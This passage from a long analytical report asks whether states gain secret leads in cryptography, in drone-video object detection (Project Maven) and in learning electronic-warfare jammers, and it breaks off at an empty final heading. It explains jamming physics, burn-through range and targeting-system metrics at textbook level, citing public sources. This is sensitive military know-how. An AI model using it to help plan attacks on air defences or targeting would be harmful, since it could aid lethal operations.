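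The forged certificate became valid on 19 February 2010. Stevens guesses that work on the attack began between the 2007 publication and the toolkit's release. The variant therefore stayed secret for at least two years, but it let its makers do little that outsiders could not already do. Their advantage was closer to a system lead, because they had found a signing service that Microsoft overlooked while phasing out MD5, and they had a way into their targets' networks. Microsoft invalidated the certificates after the discovery.

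| Technique | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | Over 6 years |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | Over 3 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 at the latest | November 1976 | At least 3 months, under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | About 16 years |
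| Chosen-prefix MD5 collisions | February 2010 at the latest | 2007 | None shown; Flame's variant stayed secret for over 2 years |

### When open research was ahead

GCHQ also missed things that academics found. In October 1977 Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented a form of public-key encryption that relied on how hard it is to work out which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis concedes that nobody in the closed community had anticipated it. He adds that schemes of this kind are weak, so GCHQ lost little by missing them.

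Digital signatures were probably a bigger omission. Diffie and Hellman introduced the idea in 1976, and the RSA memo supplied a method the following year. The papers that Cocks and Williamson wrote in 1973 and 1974 deal only with encryption. According to a document quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis was still writing in December 1977 that many people feared non-secret encryption might be unusable because of spoofing, in which someone impersonates a sender. Signatures are a remedy for this. An earlier secret paper about them may exist, but GCHQ has not claimed one in the work it has disclosed.

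Secrecy also made it harder for GCHQ to follow what outsiders were doing. Cocks learned only by chance, from reading Scientific American, that the MIT group had rediscovered his method. He later pushed for closer links with universities and set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems, Chalkdust reports.

### The conditions behind a long lead

GCHQ had three advantages in 1973: few people outside governments worked on cryptography, governments had most of the problems that needed it, and companies had little reason to pay for it. These conditions were already disappearing. According to Bomgardner, the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler warned in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as others discovered and spread the same ideas.

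A bank's request started the work on DES, so commercial demand was there from the beginning. The lead in differential cryptanalysis survived anyway because there were still few outside experts and the company that knew the secret agreed to keep it. Commerce eventually helped to end the lead by giving academics FEAL, a weaker cipher to practise on, which Biham and Shamir say motivated the first version of their attack. By the time of Flame, MD5 protected much of the internet and academics had been publishing attacks on it for years, so there was little opportunity for a secret lead in technique.

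For machine learning in general, none of the three conditions holds. The field has a huge number of researchers, and companies face most of the problems and invest enormous sums in solving them. A government that discovered a better way to train language models should expect others to find it soon. They might not publish it, because the leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and a company could also agree to stay silent, as IBM did. But keeping the discovery secret through such agreements would require one from every company that made it, and some of them are in rival countries.

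The conditions hold for some military uses of machine learning, such as jamming enemy radars. Even there, an outsider could discover the same technique by solving a similar civilian problem, much as academics went from studying FEAL to attacking DES.

The cryptographic cases are a poor guide to how long a lead based on data would last. Cocks had his idea in an evening, using some number theory, and anyone with the same training could have had it too, but nobody can reproduce a secret archive by reasoning alone.

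### The leads nobody can count

These cases cannot show how common secret leads are or how long they usually last. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal cryptographic secrets only once secrecy has no further benefit. Leads that are still useful are therefore missing from the record. The longest leads are the most likely to be missing, so the known ones tend to be shorter than secret leads in general.

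Other biases make agencies look better than they are. GCHQ was happy to publicise that it had invented public-key encryption first, but an agency has little reason to announce that it spent ten years on a problem and was beaten by a university. Without a list of the failures, nobody can say how often secret research gets ahead. The problem with Flame is different. It came to light when investigators caught it, and operators who used better methods may have escaped detection.

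Disclosure can also come long after a lead has ended. In 1985, a historian looking for secret leads would have found neither of the two that began in the 1970s. Academics had overtaken GCHQ eight years earlier, but its papers were still classified, and the public didn't yet know about differential cryptanalysis. A state could likewise have gained and lost a lead in machine learning during the past decade without anyone outside knowing.

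## Finding objects in drone video: Project Maven and civilian computer vision

Outsiders cannot rediscover drone video as they could GCHQ's mathematics, so it is a good test of whether secret data gives a state a lead. In 2017 the US military had far more drone video than it could watch. According to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, one drone recorded many terabytes a day, and a team working around the clock could study only a fraction of that. Much of the work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

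In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to automate this. The demonstration that launched the project, which Work had requested, used a model trained only on unclassified drone footage. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who would run Maven, paid a start-up $120,000 to train the model, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

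That summer, Cukor said that the project would start with 38 classes of object, most of them relevant to the fight against Islamic State, according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The government would prepare the data, and companies would compete to supply the algorithms.

### From video frame to decision

To build a detector, people draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of still frames from video and label each one. A neural network trains on these frames until its own boxes resemble the human ones. On new video, the network draws boxes and gives each one a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software drops the boxes with low scores and follows the rest from frame to frame, so that it counts a moving truck only once.

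In Maven's first version, a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then converted each box's position on the screen into map coordinates, which analysts had previously done by hand. Later versions combine the detections with radar, intercepted signals and other data. Finally, an analyst decides whether the label is right and whether anyone should act on it.

Labelling was the hard part. Allen reports that by December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. The team needed that many because the same car looks different from another height or angle, or through a worse camera. The Pentagon had years of old footage, but Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that it was unusable because it sat in cupboards and the team could not load it into current systems. Service members who volunteered to label images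 did so inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

### How to score a detector

To score a detector, testers first need a rule for when a box counts as correct. They usually compare it with a box that a person drew, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

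IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Many tests count a box as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5. This threshold is harder to meet for small objects. If a detector places its box 5 pixels too far to the right on an object 15 pixels wide, the IoU is only 0.5, but on an object 150 pixels wide the same mistake gives an IoU of about 0.94. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a car is about 15 pixels long.

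Testers can then count the correct boxes, the false alarms and the objects that the detector missed:

Precision = correct boxes ÷ all the boxes the detector drew

Recall = correct boxes ÷ all the objects that were really there

If a video shows 100 trucks and a detector draws 120 boxes, of which 80 are correct, the detector's precision is 67% (80 of 120 boxes) and its recall is 80% (80 of 100 trucks). Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores would raise recall by finding more of the trucks, but it would usually lower precision by adding false alarms.

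Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. Testers gradually lower the confidence threshold, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. A detector that found every truck before making its first false detection would score 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these scores across all classes, so a detector that is excellent on ships and poor on people gets a middling result.

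Officials and journalists mostly quote "accuracy" instead, which has no fixed meaning for a detector. The accuracy of a medical test includes the healthy patients it correctly cleared. A video frame has no equivalent number, because a detector could have drawn a box in countless empty places and didn't.

### Two accounts of the first deployment

The Pentagon began using Maven's algorithms in a war zone in December 2017, on video from ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days into the trial, they identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60% of the time. After six updates in about eight days, accuracy was around 80%, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the team had trained the algorithms on video from a different region. The new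 region had fewer buildings, more scrub, and animals that were not in the training video.

Manson's account is much less flattering. According to Kraus, the special operators who received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

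Government Executive places the trial at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, so the two accounts may describe different deployments. Both accounts could also be true of the same deployment. If 100 objects were in view and the software correctly boxed 80 of them, an officer could fairly report 80%. If it also drew 90 boxes around rocks and shadows, 53% of its boxes were wrong, and an operator would have good reason to switch it off. Shanahan was promoting a new programme and may have quoted the more favourable figure.

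### Dust, jungle and snow

The unfamiliar scrub is an example of domain shift, a difference between the data developers train a model on and the data it processes in use. A detector learns whatever separates objects from their background in its training frames. If nearly everyone in those frames stands in front of yellow dust, the network learns to recognise people partly by their contrast with yellow dust. Maven was especially exposed to this problem. In 2017 about 95% of the video from American military drones and aircraft came from the campaign in Iraq and Syria, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

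Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine in 2022. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no help in judging whether a strike had worked.

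The scores recovered after retraining. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. The team started with more than 1,500 algorithms and kept about two dozen for Ukraine. The unit using Maven passed the Ukrainians as many as 267 possible targets in a day.

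Any lead in a detector like this shrinks whenever the fighting moves, the season changes or the enemy brings new equipment, but the ability to collect new images, label them and retrain quickly lasts longer. Since 2023 the Pentagon has been preparing for a war over Taiwan by gathering pictures of Chinese ships. When the team wanted data for finding submarines, it discovered that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission, a practice the Navy changed only after some resistance. In 2025 the team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson says that accuracy at sea still falls short of what anyone would want, and that on a boat with a single camera, a splash of spray can interrupt the tracking.

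### A hundred tanks

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from Bloomberg. According to an April 2024 report carried by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the 60% applies to good weather.

Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks and these percentages measure recall. The soldiers would find 84 and Maven would find 60, or 30 if it had snowed. Nordot gives no figure for soldiers in snow, and they may find fewer tanks too, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the software.

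None of these numbers includes false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven, long after its arrival in Ukraine, still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. If the 100 tanks were spread over 100 square kilometres, Maven would produce about 1,000 false boxes along with its 60 correct ones. Its precision would be under 6%, and an analyst would have to reject about 17 boxes for every tank correctly detected. The two figures may come from different algorithms, and the false detections probably include every class of object, so the real ratio for tanks could be much better. Still, a tool with 60% accuracy could either help analysts or overwhelm them with false detections.

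The comparison also assumes that the soldiers look at every image. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If the soldiers have time for a tenth of the images, they find about 8 of the 100 tanks, while Maven, which can scan them all, still finds 60. Maven can also be faster. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

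The result also depends on how people and software divide the work. Soldiers who check only Maven's boxes can find at most 60 of the tanks. If they also search all the images themselves, and their mistakes are unrelated to Maven's, only about 6 tanks go undetected.

A good test would therefore report several numbers. *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, judged a commercial detector separately on accuracy, the number of objects it detected and the distance at which it detected them. Maven's own testers had trouble with this, partly because for a long time they had no measurement of how well humans did the same job.

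No later test comparing Maven with people seems to be public. Manson's figures for the Philippines and Ukraine came out in 2026, but they describe algorithms from years earlier. CSIS writes that the wider platform has improved dramatically since 2024 "by all accounts", but gives no detection score. Manson said in March 2026 that efforts to put automatic target recognition on the drones themselves had not succeeded.

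### Civilian detectors

Civilian researchers train and test their detectors on public datasets. The most widely used is COCO, which Microsoft and several universities released in 2014. It contains everyday photographs labelled with 80 categories of object, including cars, trucks and boats but not tanks. VisDrone, from Tianjin University, is closer to Maven's problem because its images were taken by drones, over 14 Chinese cities, and its ten categories are all people and vehicles. xView has about a million labelled objects of 60 classes in satellite images. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the NGA published it in 2018 to get outside researchers working on the problem.

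Civilian models have improved quickly on such data. Roboflow's RF-DETR, released in 2025, scores above 60% mAP on COCO and is fast enough for live video. Meta's DINOv3, from the same year, may be more important for a military because it learned from 1.7 billion images without human labels. A team that starts from a model like this needs far fewer labelled examples to train it to detect a new object, and a shortage of labels held Maven back. Meta also trained a version on satellite images.

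Microsoft offers a detector for this kind of video called *FMV Grounding* (FMV stands for full-motion video). It was trained on about 3 million labelled examples and recognises six categories: people, vehicles, bikes, aircraft, ships and other maritime objects. On Microsoft's own test set, it reaches 71.55% mAP and an average recall of 83.43%, counting a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. It takes about a fifth of a second per image on an older graphics chip.

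Microsoft's 83%, the soldiers' 84% and Maven's 60% don't show that a commercial product has overtaken the military one. Microsoft tested its model on its own images, probably similar to those it trained on, while Maven's figure is for finding tanks in a war zone. The classes differ too. Microsoft's detector can label a tank only as a vehicle, as it would a tractor, and telling those two apart is much of what an artillery officer needs.

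The choice of test data can easily affect a score more than the choice of model. Microsoft's detector gets 71.55% on the company's mixed test set but 98.76% on Mobdrone, a public set of drone images. That 27-point gap, for the same model, is larger than the gap between Maven and the soldiers. COCO scores are not comparable with either number, because COCO averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter than using 0.5 alone. Ranking Maven against a civilian detector would require running both on the same images, with the same classes and rule for counting a box as correct, and nobody has published such a test.

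### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The evidence about the whole system is better. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for artillery. That summer, software identified a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and soldiers confirmed the target and destroyed the tank with a rocket. This was the first time American soldiers had struck a target found by AI, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*. The corps developed the method in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops find possible targets, rule out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire live rounds at practice targets.

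Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied these exercises for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In an exercise rather than combat, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the cell that had handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Probasco relied largely on interviews with the system's users and builders and left out operational details, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how the corps measured performance.

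Much of the gain came from bringing the images, the map, the approvals and the damage reports together in one program, the Maven Smart System. Without it, the officers who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite data, and they sought permissions and matched munitions to targets by hand. Probasco calls building the system "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one".

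Cukor's description of the old way of working shows why integration could save so much time. He told an interviewer in March 2026 that people had spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it, CSIS reports. If that is roughly right, software that halved the gathering would have saved about 48% of their time, compared with 3% for a detector that did all the analysis instantly.

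The soldiers also treated the detectors as replaceable. When they noticed an algorithm losing accuracy as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes turned algorithms off. The project worked in 90-day cycles, sometimes gave several computer-vision companies the same task, and added or dropped suppliers.

According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official gave the detectors more credit, telling Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster. The NGA produced Maven's computer-vision models and so had an interest in crediting them, but the claim could still be true, since a fast approval process is of little use if nobody has time to search the images. Separating the effect of the detectors from that of the approval process would require repeating the same exercise without the detectors.

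### Maven in 2026

The Maven Smart System has since spread across the armed forces. A May 2024 contract was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. By 2026 all the combatant commands used it, and NATO had bought a version. That March, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered that the system become a programme of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

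CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. That figure is an extrapolation from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven 179 data sources in 2024. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

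Maven added language models later. Users reach them through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which originally ran Claude on the classified network. Manson says that the detectors, not the language models, still find targets in images. The language models work on the detectors' output. According to a former technology chief of Maven at the NGA, they can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. They also answer questions about documents that users upload.

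GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. These figures don't measure how many targets were hit or how well they were chosen. If they are roughly right, the largest recent gain in capacity came from general commercial models that do no computer vision in this system.

### Model lead or system lead?

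The Pentagon may well have better models than civilian developers for detecting a few kinds of object. A detector trained on years of pictures of Chinese destroyers, taken from ships, aircraft and buoys, should recognise them better than a civilian one. But no one has publicly demonstrated this lead, and the state has less control over the models than it appears to. Google wrote some of the early algorithms. After Google left the project, the start-up Xnor.ai maintained them until Apple bought Xnor.ai in 2020 and ended the work.

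The military has a much clearer lead in complete systems. The staff savings at Scarlet Dragon depended on connecting Maven's intelligence feeds to rocket launchers and the authority to fire them, which no civilian has.

Civilian companies could probably match the detectors within months if they had the labelled images, since companies built the detectors. They could not match the rest of the system without becoming an armed force. China's military already has its own satellites, drones and missiles, so it is better placed than any civilian laboratory to catch up.

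## Electronic warfare systems that learn to counter unfamiliar radars

Companies had many reasons to build object detectors, but almost none has a reason to jam an air-defence radar. Electronic warfare, the contest to use radio waves and deny them to an enemy, is therefore a more likely place to find a capability that only states have. One such capability would be cognitive electronic warfare, which *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines as the use of machine learning that lets aircraft learn, reprogram, adapt and counter threats in flight. An air force that mastered it could send aircraft towards a radar nobody had recorded before and expect them to work out how to jam it on the way.

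### Jamming and distance

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the target's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the target's bearing. An aircraft can hide its echo by transmitting noise on the radar's frequency, or it can send back altered copies of the pulses so that the radar shows it in the wrong place.

Noise works only if enough of it reaches the radar. For an aircraft that carries its own jammer, the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Jammer / J/S Explorer*, an online teaching tool, gives the ratio of jamming to echo as:

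J/S = P_j G_j 4πR² / (P_t G_t σ)

J is the jamming power the radar receives, and S is the power of the echo. P_j is the jammer's transmitter power, and G_j is its antenna gain, a measure of how tightly the antenna concentrates that power towards the radar. P_t and G_t are the same quantities for the radar. R is the distance between the radar and the aircraft, and σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, an area that measures how strong an echo the aircraft returns.

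The ratio of jamming to echo grows as R² because the jamming travels only one way. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the jamming's strength at the radar falls as 1/R². The radar's pulse weakens on its way to the aircraft and again on its way back, so the echo falls as 1/R⁴.

Flying closer therefore works against the jammer. Each time the distance halves, the jamming becomes 4 times stronger and the echo 16 times stronger. If the jamming is 16 times as strong as the echo at 40 km, it is 4 times as strong at 20 km, and the two are equal at 10 km. The burn-through range is the distance at which the radar can detect its target again. Radartutorial's *Electronic Warfare* puts it where the jamming and the echo are equally strong, which is 10 km here. *Burn-Through / Crossover Range*, a chapter of a US Navy handbook, gives an example in which the jamming must be about four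 times as strong as the echo to hide it. By that rule, the radar would detect this aircraft at 20 km. A stealthier aircraft can get closer before it is detected, since cutting σ to a quarter halves the burn-through range.

The formula applies when all the jammer's power falls on the radar's frequency. If that frequency is unknown, the jammer has to spread its noise across many frequencies, and the academy's lesson on *Electromagnetic Attack* warns that this dilutes it. Knowing the enemy's signal can therefore help more than having a more powerful transmitter. If the aircraft in the example spread its power evenly over 100 channels, only a hundredth of it would interfere with the radar, and the burn-through range would grow from 10 km to 100 km.

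### Why threat libraries fall behind

Most military aircraft get this knowledge from a threat library, a catalogue of known enemy radar signals and the jamming response to each. The receiver measures an incoming signal, software looks for a matching entry, and the jammer starts the listed response. Dan Kilfoyle, an engineer at Raytheon, described the logic in Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* as "If you see this, then do that."

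To keep the library current, a long chain of people must record signals, match them to equipment, devise a response, test it and load the new file onto the aircraft. Vedula and colleagues explain that this process was good enough while enemy radars changed slowly, even though updates to an aircraft's flight software took months. They estimate that countering the most advanced threats now requires reprogramming within seconds to minutes.

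Radars change faster now that software determines their signals. An older analog radar could transmit only what its circuits allowed, and developing a replacement took years, whereas the owner of a digital radar can load a new program. In Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* (2017), John Tranquilli of the defence company BAE Systems distinguished two resulting problems, unknown radars and adaptive radars. An unknown radar is either new or behaves outside its previously recorded limits, and someone can record its signal and add it to a library. An adaptive radar senses its surroundings and can design a different signal for every transmission, so a recorded signal may never appear again.

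American pilots probably encountered an unknown radar mode in 2022, while patrolling NATO's eastern flank in F-35 fighters after Russia invaded Ukraine. Colonel Craig Andrle knew from intelligence that an SA-20, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile system, was in front of him, but his jet flagged the signal without identifying it. According to Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), Andrle thought the system might be operating in "a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". Armed forces avoid using such modes in peacetime so that nobody can record them. Troops on the ground updated the data and loaded it back into the jet.

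The F-35 had failed to identify a signal. The Navy's EA-18G Growler, an aircraft built for jamming, had trouble with the next step, which is to jam the signal. Informa Markets (2021) reported that the Growler's system had no way of responding when its receivers picked up an unknown signal.

### The learning loop

A cognitive system tries to do the work of the chain of people on the ground while the aircraft is in flight. It has to separate the signals that reach the aircraft, characterise the unfamiliar one, choose a response, assess its effect and update the choice. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes much the same sequence for its radar-jamming programme.

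Software has to group the pulses that probably came from the same transmitter before it can describe that transmitter. This is hard because hostile radars share the airwaves with friendly and civilian radars, as well as phones and radios. In the lecture *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026), an engineer who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, gives a petabyte a minute as an example of the data flow.

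Characterising the signal means estimating what the radar is doing, such as searching the sky or guiding a missile. Neural networks seem to help with parts of this. Aviation Today reports that in an early DARPA study, a neural network learned to recognise how a signal carried its information and beat traditional methods at every level of background noise, although the problem was small and the categories were known.

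An electronic warfare system has more possible responses than it can try. Haigh counts more than 1,000 adjustable settings on a single radio transceiver, so the system has to use a few measurements to predict how well most combinations would work. After responding, it compares the predicted effect with the observed one.

A system that has to update during a flight can't use the usual way of training a neural network, which needs many examples. Haigh warns that rare radar modes "may be lethal before we have multiple observations". She proposes training a large network before the mission, freezing nearly all of it, and retraining only a small final part in the air. Engineers can also build in known radar physics, so that the system has less to learn.

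### Trial and error without seeing the result

Choosing a response while learning which ones work is a multi-armed bandit problem. In the standard example, a gambler faces a row of slot machines, each with a different, unknown chance of paying out. Trying more machines wastes coins on bad ones, but a gambler who settles on one too soon may never find the best. A common strategy is to play the machine with the best record most of the time and give some extra plays to those with few trials so far. For a jammer, the machines correspond to jamming techniques, and a payout corresponds to the radar losing its target.

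Researchers measure such strategies by their regret, which is the total payoff from using the best single option in every round, minus the payoff the strategy got. *Radar Anti-jamming Strategy Learning via Domain-knowledge Enhanced Online Convex Optimization* (2024) presents an algorithm that a radar can use to choose its transmissions against a jammer. Whatever the jammer does, the algorithm's regret after N rounds grows at most in proportion to √N, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret per round to a tenth.

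This guarantee may mean little against an opponent that keeps adapting, because it only compares the algorithm with the best fixed choice, and every fixed choice may be poor. The number of rounds also matters. Paul Tilghman, who ran DARPA's two programmes in this field, argued in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that a jammer's bad decision does little harm because the system can correct it almost immediately. That is plausible against a radar that is only searching, but less reassuring once a missile is in the air. A missile travelling at a kilometre a second covers 40 km in 40 seconds, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

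A more serious difficulty is that the jammer rarely gets direct evidence of its effect on the enemy's screen, so software on the aircraft has to infer the result from what the radar transmits next. Tranquilli said that BAE's models start from "the physics of what a radar must do to accomplish its task". For example, a radar that is tracking an aircraft has to keep measuring its position, so one that goes back to sweeping the whole sky has probably lost it. But the radar's crew may have handed the target to another radar, or they may be pretending to have lost it.

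A made-up example shows how much misreading results can slow learning. Suppose that technique A breaks a radar's track 80% of the time and technique B 50% of the time. If the aircraft could see the results, it would find a gap of 30 percentage points. If it reads each result correctly only 70% of the time, A appears to work in 62% of attempts and B in 50%, so the gap shrinks to 12 points. Telling them apart with the same confidence then takes about seven times as many attempts. Random misreadings eventually average out, but deliberate deception does not, and radar designers are interested in deception too. *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* (2024) studies how a radar could conceal what it is trying to measure.

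Researchers have started to include delayed and uncertain feedback in simulations of radio jamming. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), a simulated jammer must infer whether the receiver has detected it, and finds out one step late. When the receiver detects the jammer, the radios move to another channel and the jammer loses time searching for them, so the most disruptive option is not always the best one.

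A radar gets better feedback than a jammer because it can measure the interference in its own receiver. The simulated radar in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (2025) learns from a score based partly on the ratio of signal to interference and noise. Defenders can still lack some information, and the radio in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cannot see the threshold at which the jammer reacts to it. Still, the radar's better feedback suggests that machine learning could end up helping air defences more than it helps the aircraft attacking them.

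### BLADE and ARC

DARPA has worked on cognitive electronic warfare since 2010. Its BLADE programme (Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare) targeted wireless communications, and ARC (Adaptive Radar Countermeasures) targeted radars. Only BLADE has a publicly reported flight demonstration, so the best public evidence is about jamming radios. News reports sometimes treat the two programmes as one technology.

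Engineers from Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flight-tested BLADE in 2016, flying for several hours over a government test site in a modified small propeller aircraft, according to RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016). More than 25 government observers watched the system detect, characterise and jam targets that included military radios, mobile phones and specialised datalinks. Lockheed said that it countered new threats "in minutes, not months". Tilghman told Defense News that the testers had withheld information about the targets from the system beforehand.

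He called the test a success but declined to give the success rate, and he did not say which military service would take over the technology. The public accounts leave out how many kinds of signal the system faced and how often it jammed the wrong one. AFCEA's *DARPA Awards BLADE Phase 3 Contract* reports that Lockheed's contract was worth about $29 million by the programme's third phase. DARPA's *BLADE* page lists the programme as complete, and no service seems to have said publicly that it took over the technology.

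Less is publicly known about ARC. In November 2016 DARPA gave BAE another $13.3 million for it, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). BAE's programme manager said the system had already countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where a simulated radar reacts to the jamming, and would next be tested against the most advanced radars in the US inventory, according to Critical Comms' *BAE Systems receives ARC project contract*. DARPA planned a flight demonstration for 2018. In 2020 a trade report, reposted by the blog Thai Military and Asian Region (2020), still described Leidos, another contractor, as working on ARC, including laboratory demonstrations on real jamming hardware. No account of the planned flight appears to be public, and it is unclear whether ARC ended, moved into a classified programme or contributed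 to other equipment.

### The Navy's REAM programme and the Air Force

The Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures (REAM) programme is meant to fix the Growler's inability to respond to unknown signals. The Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $7.3 million contract in April 2018 to develop algorithms against "agile, adaptive, and unknown hostile radars", FlightGlobal reported. A year later it hired a smaller company, Vadum, for $9.4 million over five years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vadum to support EW project to counter waveform-agile enemy radar* (2019).

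Aviation Today once gave 2025 as the approximate date for REAM to reach the fleet. In February 2025, Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025) described it as part of a new electronic attack unit for the Growler that was still in development. In March 2026, Boeing received a $60.1 million order for the wider upgrade that includes REAM, which should be finished by February 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026). The Navy has not published a test result for REAM, and its descriptions do not make clear how much the system will learn in flight rather than only apply what engineers taught it beforehand.

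Lockheed Martin's public demonstration was more modest. In Project Overwatch, a test disclosed in February 2026, its model on an F-35 helped to tell apart transmitters that the jet's existing system had left ambiguous. Engineers then labelled new signals, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, points out that outsiders don't know how long it took to get the data to the engineers and back. The F-35 still relies on its threat library, and he calls a system that updates itself in mid-mission a "holy grail". Project Overwatch also dealt only with identification, not jamming. According to HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare*, the Air Force requested $44.3 million in fiscal year 2026 for a new programme to develop jammers that learn, and aims to give it formal programme status by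 2028.

In 2016, DARPA's scientists thought these systems could reach the battlefield within a decade. The public programmes have missed that forecast. JED's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of EW* (2026) reports that Haigh blames institutional barriers for slow adoption, and Vedula and colleagues also mention a shortage of onboard computing power. Classified systems may be further along. In 2017 Joe Ottaviano, a Lockheed director, said a Navy ship system was already designed to deal with adaptive radars, but he gave no performance figures and called testing and defining success "our biggest challenge".

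### China, Russia and India

Published Chinese work includes methods for resisting jamming. *Hình thức chiến tranh mới*, a report in the Vietnamese outlet VietTimes, summarises a journal paper by engineers at a Chinese defence electronics institute. In tests at China's National University of Defense Technology, signals designed with the help of AI reportedly cut transmission errors under heavy jamming from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and raised the data rate by nearly 300%. These are the developers' own figures, reported second-hand, and they concern communications, so they do not show that China can jam a radar it has never encountered.

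Evidence about Russia is thinner. The F-35 incident suggests that Russian-made missile systems have modes that NATO had not recorded, but a crew can switch modes by hand. AFCEA reported that US military officials had warned of falling behind Russia and China in electronic warfare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed 25 years of neglect after the Cold War and the worldwide spread of advanced electronics, but neither statement is evidence that Russia has a jammer that learns.

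India's defence research organisation is looking for companies to help build a vehicle-mounted jammer against radios that use AI to avoid interference, The Tribune reported in September 2026 (*DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios*). Like BLADE, the jammer targets communications, and under the published requirements it should cope with radios that change frequency up to 2,000 times a second.

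### Public algorithms and secret recordings

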